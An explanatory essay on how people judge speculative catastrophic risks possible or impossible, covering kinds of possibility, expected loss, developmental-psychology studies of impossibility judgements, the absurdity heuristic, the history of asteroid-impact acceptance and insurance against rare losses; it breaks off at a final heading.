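# Feasibility judgements and the dismissal of speculative catastrophic risks

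## Possible, feasible, probable and desirable

A feasibility judgement is a judgement about whether something can happen, or whether people can bring it about. Such judgements matter most in discussions of speculative scenarios, which have not happened and depend on something nobody has yet shown to be feasible. Scenarios that have been speculative at some point include tiny machines that copy themselves without limit, an engineered pathogen that causes a pandemic, a particle collision that destroys the Earth and an AI system that escapes human control. Many people dismiss such a catastrophe as soon as they hear it described, because it seems impossible to them.

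People who dismiss a speculative catastrophic risk usually reason that it cannot happen, so its consequences need no thought. The inference is valid, since an impossible event will harm nobody and preparing for it is wasted effort. The premise is usually the problem. People easily move from "nobody has shown that this can happen", which describes the state of the evidence, to "this cannot happen", a claim about the world that needs evidence of its own.

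*Accounting for Possibilities in Decision Making* (Betz 2016), a guide for decision analysts, offers a vocabulary for avoiding this mistake. To "verify" a possibility is to show that a hypothesis is consistent with background knowledge, which is much less than showing that it is true. To "falsify" a possibility is to show that the hypothesis is false, given that knowledge. Many speculative scenarios have been neither verified nor falsified, and the mistake is to treat them as falsified. *If and Then* (Nordmann 2007), a critique of speculative ethics, identifies the opposite mistake in some writing on future technology, where the writer observes that nobody can be sure a thing is impossible and takes this as reason enough to treat it as a serious prospect.

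Betz cites the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson's point that, when probabilities are missing, the line between possible and impossible influences a decision as much as the choice of decision rule does. For example, the rule "choose the option whose worst possible outcome is least bad" can lead to different choices depending on which outcomes someone has already ruled out as impossible.

### Kinds of possibility

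The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Varieties of Modality* (2012) lists ten uses of the word "cannot". Two are especially easy to confuse. Nothing can travel faster than light, because that would violate a law of nature. One cannot get from London to New York in less than an hour, because nobody has yet built a plane that fast. Both sentences are true, but new technology could make only the second false. So if something cannot be done with current technology, it doesn't follow that we will never need to think about its consequences.

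A scenario is *logically possible* if its description contains no contradiction. This test rules out a married bachelor but not a spaceship that travels faster than light, so it excludes very little. A scenario is *physically possible* if the laws of nature allow it. It is *feasible*, or technically possible, if people with stated means could bring it about by a stated time.

Nordmann, a philosopher and historian of science, distinguishes the possible, which is everything that does not contradict the laws of nature, from the feasible, which is everything that humans can build. He relates this to Alasdair Urquhart's remark about thought experiments in cognitive science that a computing machine may exist in the purely mathematical sense even though it would need too many resources for anyone to construct it. Nordmann complains that promises made for nanotechnology often assume that engineers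 can build whatever physics permits. But his phrase "all that humans can build" includes neither a date nor a budget, so two people can disagree about feasibility because one has the next ten years in mind and the other the next thousand.

These three kinds are nested. Whatever is feasible is physically possible, and whatever is physically possible is logically possible, but neither implication holds in reverse. *Epistemic possibility*, by contrast, depends on knowledge. A scenario is epistemically possible for a person or community if what they know does not rule it out, so it can be possible for one person and impossible for another who is better informed. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Modality* illustrates this with Goldbach's conjecture, the unproven claim that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes. Mathematicians can rightly say that it may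 be true and that it may be false, although on the usual view of mathematics one of those alternatives, nobody knows which, is impossible in the strongest sense.

"For all we know, it could happen" is therefore a modest statement, and sometimes people make it too easily. The encyclopedia repeats a case from the philosopher Ian Hacking in which the mate of a salvage ship misreads an old log and announces that a wreck may lie in a certain bay. Nobody aboard knows otherwise, but a more careful reading of the log would have shown that the ship went down at least thirty miles further south. Hacking concludes that the mate said something false. On this view, something is epistemically possible only if it is consistent with what someone already knows and with what readily available checks would show. Applied to catastrophes, this counts equally against alarming claims that an afternoon's calculation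 would refute and against confident denials by people who have not done the calculation.

*Probability* is a number from 0 to 1 that expresses either an objective chance or a degree of belief. A possible event may have any probability from nearly 0 to 1. Engineers can estimate the probability that a machine part will fail if it has a long service record, but for speculative technology there is often no such basis for an estimate. Hansson (2005), in *Great Uncertainty About Small Things*, observes that nobody knew whether the nanodevices then under ethical debate would ever be feasible, and that too little was known about the dangers to estimate their probability meaningfully.

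*Desirability* is how good or bad an outcome would be, whether or not it can happen. A cure for every disease would be desirable even if it were physically impossible.

### Powered flight as seen in 1890

An informed observer in 1890 could have asked whether a heavier-than-air machine could carry a person under its own power. The idea contains no contradiction, and birds were the best evidence on whether it was physically possible. Writing to the American engineer Octave Chanute that year, Louis-Pierre Mouillard, a French student of bird flight, offered two local vultures as "professors" and called them "brilliant demonstrators". The vultures showed that no law of nature keeps heavy bodies out of the air, but not that an engine could do the work of muscle or that a machine could carry a man's weight.

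Whether powered flight was feasible depended on the date. In 1890 nobody had combined a light enough engine with a way of controlling the machine. Within a few years Hiram Maxim had built a steam engine that weighed only 8 pounds per horsepower, which eased the weight problem but left the others. The Wright brothers flew on 17 December 1903. Powered flight was therefore not feasible by 1890, as far as anyone can tell, but it was feasible by 1903. Someone who called it "not feasible" without giving a date could have meant either year.

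Since flight was in fact possible, no one in 1890 can have known that it was impossible, however sure they felt. It was therefore epistemically possible even for the scoffers, because their belief was false and a false belief cannot rule out a possibility. But false certainty and knowledge feel much the same to the person who has them.

People generally thought flight unlikely, but nobody had figures for its probability. Chanute thought the subject fit for engineering students at Cornell, and he lectured to them on *Aerial Navigation* in May 1890. But three years later, in his *Opening Address* to a conference on flight, he conceded that the public had "little interest, and still less confidence" in it. When he introduced Wilbur Wright's *Some Aeronautical Experiments* (1901) to an audience in Chicago, he recalled that engineers had "fought shy" of the whole field until recent years. Even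 in his survey in The Popular Science Monthly (1904), published three months after the first flight, he wrote only of "dawnings of two possible solutions".

People had still asked whether flying machines would be a good thing. Erasmus Darwin and Tennyson both imagined them at war decades before one flew, and they could be right about air warfare even though no engineer could yet build an aeroplane.

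### Three forms of dismissal

Dismissing a scenario means leaving its consequences out of a decision. People do this in three ways, and may switch between them in a single conversation.

People who dismiss a speculative catastrophic risk may deny that the scenario is possible. This is the strongest claim, and according to Betz it requires them to hold both that present knowledge rules the scenario out and that this knowledge is correct. A derivation from well-tested physical law can support such a claim, but a single working example refutes it.

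They may grant that the scenario is possible but call it too unlikely to count. That requires an estimate of the probability and a view about how low is low enough. In ordinary speech, this position is hard to tell apart from a denial that the scenario is possible. On one theory reviewed in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a proposition is epistemically possible only if its probability, given what a person knows, reaches some threshold above zero. If people talk this way, someone who says "that's impossible" may mean only that the probability is low. On the philosopher Michael Huemer's account, which the encyclopedia also describes, ruling something out requires enough justification to regard the question as settled, and how much is enough varies with the context. It seems reasonable to add that a standard good enough for small talk may be too lax for a decision on which many lives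 depend.

People may also refuse to reason from a scenario because they consider it hypothetical, or science fiction. They have then made no claim about what can happen, so evidence that the scenario is feasible does not really address their objection. A scenario is also left out of the decision when nobody has thought of it. Early industrialists did not plan for global warming because the idea of a worldwide greenhouse effect was beyond the science of their day.

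### Supposing and asserting

When people refuse to reason from a supposition, it is often because they confuse a conditional with an assertion. Someone who says that a scenario would have a certain consequence is not claiming that the scenario will happen, or even that it can. A person can consistently accept the conditional and reject the scenario, just as an insurer can work out what a flood would cost in a town that it expects to stay dry.

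In terms of probability:

P(S and C) = P(S) × P(C given S)

An analyst can study how likely an accident is to cause a catastrophe without settling how likely the accident itself is. Suppose an analyst concludes that a certain accident would have a 50 per cent chance of causing a famine. If the accident has a 1 per cent chance of occurring, the chance of a famine by this route is 0.5 per cent. Someone who thinks the accident is far less likely can keep the 50 per cent estimate and change only the 1 per cent.

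The opposite mistake is to drop the "if", so that the 50 per cent becomes a forecast of famine. Nordmann calls this foreshortening the conditional. For example, he finds it legitimate to say that if we could ever conquer ageing, we would have to ask whether withholding the treatment was tantamount to murder. In the foreshortened version, people who doubt that research can deliver immortality are already complicit in murder. He contrasts this with the statement that the Netherlands will be submerged within decades if current warming trends continue. In his account, that statement rightly led people to examine the "if" clause and ask whether the trend was real and what could stop it.

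This suggests a reason to examine a scenario's consequences early. Whether a scenario is unlikely enough to ignore depends partly on how much harm it would do. Someone who refuses to suppose that it happens can't find out how much harm that is, so they can't say whether it is safe to ignore.

### Expected loss

The usual way to combine likelihood and harm is expected loss, the probability of an outcome multiplied by the size of the loss. For a 1 in 1,000 chance of a million deaths:

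1/1,000 × 1,000,000 deaths = 1,000 deaths

The result is useful for comparing risks. A 1 in 10 chance of 5,000 deaths has an expected loss of 500, so on this measure the million-death scenario is twice as serious, although it is a hundred times less likely. The result does not predict how many people will die, because in this example either a million people die or, far more likely, nobody does.

Mathematicians have calculated such values since the 17th century. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Risk* (2007), risk analysts began calling them "risk" with WASH-1400, a 1975 reactor safety study, and some now regard this as the only correct use of the word. Several philosophers find the definition too narrow. It does explain why the original inference holds when its premise is true, because a probability of zero gives an expected loss of zero, whatever the size of the catastrophe.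 If the probability is merely small, the expected loss can still be large.

Ruling out one disaster does not show that a technology is safe. As *The Epistemology of Technological Risk* notes, a probability always refers to a specified event or type of event, and knowing it gives no overview of what else might go wrong.

### Two ways of being wrong

Anyone who decides whether to attend to a scenario can raise a false alarm, which statisticians call a type I error, or miss a danger, which they call a type II error.

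| | The danger is real | The danger is unreal |
|---|---|---|
| People attend to it | They bear the cost of attention and may avert some or all of the loss | Type I error: they waste money and effort, neglect other dangers and may give up a useful technology |
| People dismiss it | Type II error: they suffer the loss, and suffer it unprepared | They lose nothing |

Suppose a danger has probability p and would cause a loss L, and that attention to it costs c and averts a share r of the loss. Attention is worth its cost, on average, when p × r × L is greater than c. If research could avert a tenth of the deaths in the million-death scenario above, at a probability of 1 in 1,000, it would save 100 lives in expectation. If the true probability were 1 in 10 million, the same research would save a hundredth of a life in expectation, and the money would almost certainly do more good elsewhere.

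How much evidence to demand depends on how bad each kind of mistake would be, a problem philosophers of science discuss as inductive risk. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of an aeroplane engine that may have a serious defect. Delaying a sound aircraft is a nuisance, but flying a defective one may kill everybody aboard, so the airline should delay the flight if it suspects a defect, even without proof. Science, by contrast, normally puts the burden of proof on whoever claims a new effect, because textbooks would otherwise fill up with errors. If the first toxicity tests on a new chemical are suspicious but inconclusive, textbooks should not yet call it dangerous, but a regulator may still be right to restrict it. Scientists can be correct to say that a risk has not been shown to be possible, even when that is a poor reason for doing nothing about it.

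Taking a possibility seriously also means giving up more in some cases than in others. Hansson imagines a visitor to an arms factory who puts a newly finished pistol to his head, intending to pull the trigger for fun. Someone warns him that it could be loaded. There is no reason to think it is, but he should heed the warning anyway, because he gives up nothing by putting the pistol down. Hansson also considers a proposal to stop research on nanodevices that carry drugs to a target organ, because they might prove toxic after many years of use. This argument is much less persuasive, since the devices might cure diseases better than existing treatments do. Long-term toxicity testing would address the same worry while giving up less, so it may be justified even if the suspicion is too weak to justify a ban.

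## How people decide that something is impossible

People usually judge whether an unfamiliar event could happen long before they compare it with any law of nature. Psychologists have studied such judgements mostly in young children, who often call an event impossible when it is merely unusual. Adults make this mistake less often, but the experiments on children show it most clearly.

### Pet zebras and red marbles

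Most later work builds on *Improbable or Impossible?* (2007), a study by the developmental psychologists Andrew Shtulman and Susan Carey. In their first experiment, they asked 48 children, aged four, six and eight, and 16 adults whether various events could happen in real life. Some events were ordinary, such as eating an apple. Others were impossible, such as walking through a brick wall or turning applesauce back into an apple. The rest were strange but possible, such as keeping a zebra as a pet, growing a beard down to one's toes or drinking onion juice.

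Children of all ages agreed with the adults about the ordinary events and the impossible ones, but not about the strange ones. *Denying the possible* (Goulding, Shtulman and colleagues, 2026), a review of this research, reports that four- to six-year-olds mostly said the strange events could not happen, while adults accepted them about as readily as the ordinary ones. Eight-year-olds accepted more of them, but still far fewer than adults. Other research groups have since found the same thing with different events and materials, and with children in China and Iran.

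The children might have misunderstood the question, taking "could" to mean "should" or "normally would", so researchers have tried other wordings. When they asked whether an event would require magic, some children said that finding an alligator under the bed would, though more had said it was impossible. Pabla and colleagues (2025), in *Children's Judgments of Possibility Align With Their Judgments of Actuality*, asked whether anyone had ever done the strange things, and got much the same answers as when they asked whether anyone could. But children were somewhat more likely to say that a person could have a pet peacock than that anyone ever had, which suggests they understood that some possible things never happen.

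Children do accept one kind of rare event. If they see a bag that contains ten blue marbles and one red one, they generally understand that someone could pull out the red one without looking. A chance of 1 in 11 is not very small, but it may matter more that the child can see every possible outcome. As Goulding and colleagues point out, nobody has to think of the red marble, because it is there in the bag. To accept a pet zebra, a child has to imagine how someone came to own it. Speculative catastrophes are like the zebra, since nobody can list everything a new technology might do and count the bad outcomes.

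### Circumstances, precedents and permission

Shtulman and Carey proposed that children judge whether an event is possible by trying to think of circumstances in which it could happen. A child who hears about onion juice tries to imagine how anyone could get some, fails, and concludes that nobody could. The child mistakes a gap in knowledge for a fact about the world, as do adults who assume that an unproven scenario is impossible.

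On this account, adults do the opposite and presume that an event is possible unless they can think of something that would prevent it. The reasons people give fit this idea. One young child explained that a person could not live without a heart because "you would die in five minutes", which only describes what would follow. Older children and adults tend to name a fact or principle that rules the event out. Parents may help children think this way. Nolan-Reyes and colleagues watched parents read a picture book with their children. Some parents speculated about how strange events might come about, for example that someone could tame a lion if they got it as a baby, and their children judged more of those events possible afterwards.

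But people may think of their reasons only after they have made up their minds. Nancekivell and Friedman asked six- and seven-year-olds how strange and impossible events could come about, and the children suggested, for example, that a peacock or a unicorn might come from a pet shop. Most of them still denied that the events could happen in real life. Although they may have been thinking of how such things would happen in a story, being able to describe how an event could come about did not make them believe it was possible.

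Goulding and colleagues found something similar when they explained to children how a juicer works, using either apple juice or pickle juice as the example. The children who heard about apple juice were no more willing than before to accept that cauliflower juice is possible. More of those who heard about pickle juice, another unusual juice, accepted it, although both groups had learned the mechanism.

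Brandon Goulding and Ori Friedman have argued that people often judge whether an event is possible by searching their memory for precedents, which are known events similar enough to make the new one seem possible. A child asked whether someone could have a pet zebra thinks of the pets they know about, finds nothing similar and says no. In *Children affirm the possibility of improbable events*, they told 120 children aged four to six either ordinary or improbable facts. Children who had heard about a pet elephant were more likely to say that a pet zebra was possible, but hearing an unrelated strange fact did not have this effect.

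If the precedent account is right, adults think more things are possible than children do partly because they have heard of more things. Most people think someone could live to 120 but not to 200, though few could name a biological fact that rules out 200. They know of people who have lived somewhat past 100 but of nobody who has come close to 200.

In *Possibility judgments may depend on assessments of similarity to known events*, Goulding and Friedman (2021) tested whether events seem more possible to people who know of similar ones. They gave American adults a list of 80 events, from eating an apple to living for a thousand years. One group of 56 people rated, from 1 to 5, whether each event could ever happen, and another group of 64 rated whether they had heard of it or a similar event happening. The average ratings had a correlation of 0.92, where 1 is a perfect match. Much of that was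 inevitable because the list included events as familiar as eating an apple and as unheard of as walking through a wall. Goulding and Friedman then removed the events that people found plainly familiar or plainly impossible. Among the remaining 18, the correlation was 0.61, so similarity to known events accounted for a little over a third of the variation in how possible they seemed. That estimate is rough because there were so few events, and the 95% confidence interval for the correlation runs from about 0.2 to 0.8.

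These are averages over many people, so they cannot show that any one person consults their memory in this way. Goulding and Friedman also concede that a five-point scale may have measured how likely an event seemed rather than whether it seemed possible at all. In a 2023 study, they again found that adults' judgements of similarity to past events predicted their judgements of possibility. De Brigard and colleagues (2021), in *Perceived similarity of imagined possible worlds affects judgments of counterfactual plausibility*, found a related pattern across seven studies with 6,405 participants. People found a "what if" about the past more plausible when the imagined world seemed more like the real one.

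Searching for precedents can also make people too credulous. Many adults say that a brain transplant is possible, and Goulding and Friedman suggest that this is because it sounds like a heart transplant. The resemblance is superficial, because surgeons do not know how to reconnect a severed spinal cord. How plausible a speculative technology seems may therefore depend on which comparison people are offered. The 1918 influenza is an obvious precedent for an engineered pandemic, but a swarm of self-copying machines will seem unprecedented to most people, even though bacteria copy themselves.

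Young children often deny that people can break rules. Many say that nobody could wear pyjamas to school or falsely tell a parent that school is closed. Children under six in the United States and Nepal have said that people cannot act against various social and moral norms. Neither precedents nor circumstances explain these answers, because children have often seen rules broken and have broken some themselves, so they know that it happens and how. Shtulman and the psychologist Jonathan Phillips concluded that young children do not fully separate what can happen from what is allowed to happen. This would mean that children judge onion juice and pet peacocks impossible because they think such things are wrong or not allowed.

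This account does not fit all the evidence. If children called acts impossible because they seemed improper, they would deny forbidden acts more firmly than merely odd ones, but they do the opposite. They are also more likely to say that drinking onion juice is impossible than that someone should be punished for it. Goulding and colleagues suggest combining the accounts. Young children may begin with a single broad category of things they do not expect, including miracles, crimes and unusual drinks, and call everything in it impossible. The precedents they know would then explain why some children think pickle-flavoured ice cream is possible while almost none think the same of an alligator under the bed. Thinking about causes would explain how older children and adults revise their first reactions. The proposal fits the evidence, but nobody has yet tested it as a whole.

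### Immoral acts under time pressure

Adults normally know that immoral acts are possible, but their first reactions look more like a child's. *Morality Constrains the Default Representation of What Is Possible* (Phillips and Cushman, 2017) reported three studies of what adults assume is possible before they reflect. In the best known, participants read about people with a problem, such as someone whose car breaks down on the way to the airport, and judged whether various responses were possible. The driver could take a taxi (ordinary), levitate to the airport (physically impossible), hijack a passing car (immoral), or sell his own car in exchange for a lift (irrational).

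In one study, participants considered 144 possibilities. Half had to answer within a second and a half, and the others had time to think. In an account for general readers, *By default, people treat immoral actions as impossible*, Phillips (2017) reports that the hurried participants called immoral and irrational acts impossible almost 40 per cent of the time, while those who had reflected rarely did. Time pressure made no real difference to judgements of ordinary acts. Harvard Gazette's *Me, steal?* (2017) gives higher figures for immoral acts alone, with as many as half called impossible under time pressure and a quarter after reflection. Leaving out the irrational acts may explain part of the gap, but "rarely" and "a quarter" are still hard to reconcile. In both accounts, time pressure made people much more likely to call an immoral act impossible.

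Phillips thinks that the habit is useful. A stranded driver has many options, and it saves time to consider only those that would work and be acceptable. Fiery Cushman, his co-author, told the Harvard Gazette that it may also help people behave well, because an option that seems impossible is not tempting. The shortcut suits someone choosing what to do, but it may mislead someone predicting what other people will do, because other people, such as hijackers, may consider options that the forecaster dismisses.

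Watkins and Brandt (2019), in *The moral landscape of war*, repeated the experiment as a registered report, a format in which a journal reviews the plan before anyone collects the data. They found the same effect, and its strength varied with how immoral the act was, for example between killing a person and torturing a child. They also tried scenarios set in wartime, when killing enemy combatants is permitted. The wartime setting did not change people's judgements in the way Watkins and Brandt had expected, so it remains unclear how closely these quick reactions follow the rules of a particular situation.

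According to Goulding and colleagues, having to answer quickly does not make adults more likely to call merely improbable events impossible. Their experiments therefore cannot explain why an adult would dismiss an asteroid impact or an accident in a physics laboratory. They are more relevant to catastrophes that somebody would have to cause on purpose, such as the release of an engineered pathogen. People who think "nobody would do that" may be mistaking a belief about what decent people do for a belief about what can happen. Wishful thinking is different because it depends on what people hope for rather than what they think is allowed.

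An official assessing such a threat has far more than a second and a half, and reflection removed most of the effect. But Phillips and Cushman found that some considered judgements, such as whether a person was forced to act as they did, rely on the quick sense of what is possible. Careful people could therefore carry a first reaction into a slow decision without noticing it, though nobody in these studies was assessing a threat.

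### From onion juice to new technology

Most of this research is on children, and nearly all of it is about everyday life. The adult participants were mostly members of the public who answered questions online. None of these experiments tested how physicists judge reactors or how biologists judge pathogens, so any conclusion about how experts judge new technology is an inference.

Experts may do better because they know more of the mechanisms that could bring an event about and more of the principles that could rule it out. Someone who can derive an answer from those principles doesn't need a precedent. But an expert on one part of a technology may know little about the rest. An engineer who understands steam engines, for example, may not know how to balance an aeroplane. Experts in that position may fall back on whether the idea sounds like anything familiar.

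Experts may also fail to check judgements that they should check. Ronfard and colleagues (2025) propose that people reflect on a first impression only when they feel unsure of it. This would explain why both children and adults take longer to judge strange events than ordinary or truly impossible ones. It would also mean that nothing prompts a confident person to reconsider. Goulding and colleagues add that someone who lacks the relevant knowledge may feel certain because they cannot think of any way for the event to happen. Such a person has no doubts, so becoming better at noticing doubts would not help them.

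The same review mentions people who confidently said that radio signals could not cross oceans or that flying machines could not leave the ground. It also mentions alchemists and inventors of perpetual motion machines, who wasted their effort on the impossible. These examples show that educated people err in both directions, but not which error is more common, because writers choose them for being striking.

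### The absurdity heuristic

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on rationality and the risks of AI, has described a habit similar to searching for precedents, which he calls the absurdity heuristic. People who use it judge a claim improbable because it clashes with what they know to be typical. Heavy things fall, for example, so they doubt a claim that something heavy floated upwards. This rule of thumb is usually right, and it saves people from investigating every story about perpetual motion or little blue men.

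In a passage that the blogger Scott Alexander quotes in *Absurdity Bias, Neom Edition*, Yudkowsky says that people who know the underlying laws should trust a calculation over their impression that something is absurd. Anyone who can work out how fast a helium balloon will rise, for example, has no reason to care that rising objects are odd. His historical example is the radio pioneer Lee de Forest, whose accusers in 1913 called it fraudulent and "absurd" to say that radio would soon carry the human voice across the Atlantic. Engineers sent speech from Virginia to Paris by radio in 1915.

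Yudkowsky extends the point to any abstract evidence that conflicts with a surface impression, including statistics. For example, he says people may reject the claim that extra spending on medicine does not improve health, whatever the studies find, because everyone knows that medicine cures. He also thinks the heuristic fails for the distant future, because what counts as typical changes a great deal over fifty years. Someone who judges the 2070s by their resemblance to the present will call many true predictions absurd.

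He does not conclude that anything might happen. He observes that no surprise of the 20th century broke the law of conservation of energy, which physicists already knew in 1850. After Einstein, they had to widen the law to count mass as a form of energy. Conflict with a law like that is far better evidence that something is impossible than conflict with what usually happens.

His most ambitious claim is that for predictions about the future, crying "absurd" has done worse than saying "I don't know". One can work out what this would require. A common way to score a forecast is to take the probability that the forecaster gave to what actually happened, and charge a penalty equal to minus its natural logarithm. Someone who says "I don't know" to a yes-or-no question gives each answer 50 per cent, and pays 0.69 whatever happens. Someone who gives every absurd-sounding idea a 1 per cent chance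 pays 0.01 when the idea comes to nothing and 4.61 when it comes true. If a fraction f of the ideas come true, the average penalty is:

f × 4.61 + (1 − f) × 0.01

This is greater than 0.69 only if f is greater than about 0.15. So the scoffer does worse than the person who said they didn't know only if more than roughly one in seven absurd-sounding ideas comes true.

That rate seems too high for all the ideas people have ever laughed at, most of them forgotten. Yudkowsky reasons from things that happened in the 20th century and would have sounded absurd in the 19th, so the scoffer is wrong about every one. His claim is more convincing as a warning about extreme confidence. Under a logarithmic scoring rule, a scoffer who gives each idea one chance in a million loses 13.8 points for every mistake. If slightly more than one idea in twenty comes true, that scoffer does worse than someone who professes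 ignorance by giving every idea even odds.

Alexander partly defends the heuristic. He had mocked Neom, a planned Saudi city whose main building he described as a skyscraper as long as Ireland, and a reader objected that he had offered little argument beyond its absurdity. Alexander replies that every argument eventually relies on dismissing something as absurd. If he showed that Neom would cost ten times its budget, he would still be assuming that the Saudis cannot build ten times more cheaply than anyone else. If he investigated Saudi building costs, he would still be assuming that they are not hiding some extraordinary construction technique. At some point he has to dismiss some possibility as too silly to check, or he would never finish the argument.

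He suggests that it is fair, in a discussion, to stop at the first level at which everyone present agrees that the alternative is absurd, but not when people disagree. As a young man he looked for rebuttals of a book that claimed scientific proof of extrasensory perception, and found sceptics who merely laughed at it. He thought they were useless to anyone who wanted to know what was wrong with the studies. By this rule, ridicule is a poor reply to a speculative risk once informed people take it seriously, even if the sceptics are right.

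*Absurdity Bias, Neom Edition* gives less help to someone thinking alone, and Alexander calls his answer mediocre. He recommends keeping a record of predictions. A person whose 1 per cent predictions come true a third of the time is giving up on ideas too early. He also suggests listening when a trusted person objects, and occasionally checking a belief that seems beyond doubt.

His last suggestion is to ask why an idea came up at all. The idea that a random number between one and a million will be 282,058 needs little thought, because nothing pointed to that number. Neom deserves a little more, since a government proposed to spend $500 billion on it, and a sceptic should be able to explain why it would do that if the plan were hopeless. Alexander's explanation is that the king is a megalomaniac whom nobody dares to contradict. He admits that he hates this style of argument, which explains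 away a belief by pointing to the believer's motives. It can be used against almost any belief. A critic of speculative risks may say that researchers talk about catastrophe to attract funding, and a believer may say that companies deny the risk to protect their profits, but neither claim bears on whether the catastrophe can happen.

### Stones from the sky

The history of ideas about asteroids shows how much judgements of impossibility depend on which precedents people are willing to accept. In the 18th century many European scholars denied that stones fell from the sky, although country people had often reported seeing it. When a stone came down near Lucé in France in 1768, a committee of the French Academy of Sciences that included the chemist Antoine Lavoisier analysed it and decided that it was an ordinary rock struck by lightning. Most scholars thought there were no small objects in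 the space between the planets, so the committee had no idea where such a stone could have come from and found it easier to doubt the witnesses.

The German physicist Ernst Chladni collected old reports of fireballs and falling stones, and argued in 1794 that the stones came from space. More falls followed in Italy and England. In 1802 the chemist Edward Howard found that stones that had fallen in different countries had similar compositions and contained nickel, unlike the rocks around them. In April 1803 about 3,000 stones fell near L'Aigle in Normandy. The French government sent the physicist Jean-Baptiste Biot to investigate, and his report convinced most of the remaining doubters.

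Accepting that small stones fall from space did not lead people to accept that large ones do. In 1891 Grove Karl Gilbert, a leading American geologist, surveyed a crater more than a kilometre wide in Arizona and attributed it to a steam explosion. This was a reasonable guess, because geologists knew of many volcanic craters but no impact craters. The mining engineer Daniel Barringer spent much of his life and fortune arguing that a huge meteorite had made the crater. The geologist Eugene Shoemaker and his colleagues largely settled the matter in 1960, when they reported that the rocks there contained coesite, a kind of silica that forms only under enormous pressure. In 1980 Luis and Walter Alvarez and their colleagues reported unusually large amounts of iridium, a metal rare in the Earth's crust, in clay laid down at the end of the age of the dinosaurs. They proposed that an asteroid about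 10 kilometres across had caused the mass extinction at that time.

By the early 1990s the scientific case for taking asteroid impacts seriously was fairly complete. In 1992 a NASA working group proposed a telescope survey to find most of the large asteroids whose orbits bring them near the Earth. In January 1994 Clark Chapman and David Morrison estimated in *Nature* that there was a 1 in 10,000 chance that an asteroid or comet large enough to kill a substantial part of humanity would hit the Earth within the next century. If that part were a quarter of the 5.6 billion people then alive, the expected loss would be 140,000 deaths a century, or 1,400 a year. But astronomers who worked on the problem complained of a "giggle factor" when they explained it to officials.

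In March 1993 Carolyn Shoemaker, Eugene Shoemaker and David Levy discovered Shoemaker-Levy 9, a comet that Jupiter's gravity had pulled apart into about twenty pieces. Astronomers calculated that the pieces would hit Jupiter in July 1994, and telescopes around the world recorded the impacts for almost a week. Some left dark marks as wide as the Earth. That summer a committee of the US House of Representatives asked NASA to plan a search for large asteroids and comets near the Earth, and in 1998 NASA adopted the goal of finding 90 per cent of the near-Earth asteroids more than a kilometre across within ten years.

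The collision added little to what astronomers knew about the danger to the Earth. Jupiter is much larger, and its gravity draws in far more comets, so an impact there is almost no evidence of how often one happens here. But the collision did provide a precedent that millions of people had watched on television. It is hard to tell how much this precedent influenced the search programme, because Congress had already asked NASA to study the hazard in 1990, three years before anyone had seen the comet.

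## How small probabilities come to be treated as zero

People who accept that an event could happen may still ignore it when making a decision because it seems too unlikely. Psychologists and economists have studied this habit mostly through insurance, since what people will pay for cover shows how much weight they give a risk.

### Some bid nothing and others bid too much

*Insurance for low-probability hazards* (McClelland, Schulze and Coursey, 1993) describes two experiments in which people bid for insurance with real money. In the first, they could lose $4, and the probability of the loss ranged from 1 to 90 per cent. The average bid was close to the expected loss at every probability except the lowest. At 1 per cent the expected loss was 4 cents, but some people bid nothing and others bid far more. The second experiment kept the probability at 1 per cent and raised the loss to $40. The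 bids again formed two peaks, which persisted over 50 rounds. Experience may have taught the bidders little, because at 1 per cent a round, 50 independent rounds pass without a loss about 60 per cent of the time.

When responses split like this, the average describes hardly anybody. A survey might find that the public overreacts to a rare danger on average, even though many respondents ignore it completely.

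*Protecting Against Low-Probability Disasters* (Schade, Kunreuther and Koellinger, 2012) found the same split with large sums of money and very small probabilities. When the probabilities were ambiguous rather than exact, fewer people refused to pay anything and the rest offered more. But raising an ambiguous probability by a factor of 1,000 had almost no effect on what people would pay. That amount depended much more on how worried they felt than on how likely they thought the loss was. Probabilities of speculative catastrophes are nearly always ambiguous, so if these results carry over, we can infer little from a person's alarm or indifference about the probability they would give if asked.

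*Preference for Insuring against Probable Small Losses* (1977), an earlier series of laboratory studies, found that people bought more insurance against fairly likely small losses than against unlikely large ones. This is odd, because large losses are the ones people can least afford. One explanation is that each further dollar lost hurts less than the one before, so people would rather gamble than pay a certain premium. Another is that people do not protect themselves at all against a loss whose probability is below some threshold. The threshold better explains the zero bids in the later experiments, since someone who merely disliked paying premiums should still have bid a few cents.

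### Thresholds of concern about floods

Howard Kunreuther, an economist who studied disaster insurance, has proposed that people unconsciously set a threshold probability, which he calls p*. If they think a danger is less likely than p*, they treat its probability as zero and see no need for protection.

Flood insurance seems to fit this account. *The impact of regret and worry on the threshold level of concern* (Robinson and Botzen, 2018) reports that American studies have found many homeowners in flood-prone areas go without it, even when the premiums are subsidised. *Broad Bracketing for Low Probability Events* (Chaudhry, Hand and Kunreuther, 2020) cites an official estimate that 17 per cent of the residents most affected by Hurricane Harvey, which flooded part of Texas in 2017, had flood insurance. But people may be uninsured for other reasons, such as being short of money, expecting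 the government to compensate them or wrongly believing that their home insurance covers floods.

Robinson and Botzen looked for thresholds more directly, in an online experiment with 1,041 Dutch homeowners. They asked participants to imagine that a flood would do €60,000 of damage to their house, with no government compensation, and to say how much they would pay for insurance at nine yearly flood probabilities, from 1 in 10,000 to 95 per cent. Robinson and Botzen excluded 59 people who would not pay at any probability. Of the other 982, 79.7 per cent would pay something even at 1 in 10,000, where the expected loss is only €6 a year. Another 13.3 per cent would start paying at 1 in 1,000, and the rest only at higher probabilities.

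So if most of these homeowners had a threshold, it was below 1 in 10,000. People who worried about floods, or who expected to regret being uninsured, tended to have lower thresholds, but the two feelings together explained only about 2 per cent of the variation. The answers were somewhat inconsistent, as 46 per cent of the 982 participants offered to pay more at least once for cover against a less likely flood. Participants were shown the danger and its probability and had to name a price, which rarely happens in ordinary life. Many people who ignore floods at home may never have compared the probability with any threshold.

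Kunreuther and Pauly (2004), in *Neglecting Disaster*, suggest that neglect of this kind can come from sensible behaviour. Finding out the true probability of a rare event takes time and effort, so it is only worth doing if the expected benefit is large enough. Suppose someone thinks the best available flood policy could benefit them by at most $30, and choosing one would take an evening they value at $50. They are better off spending the evening on something else. But the $30 is a rough guess, and if they have badly underestimated the danger, they will never do the research that would correct it.

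### The weight of a 1 per cent chance

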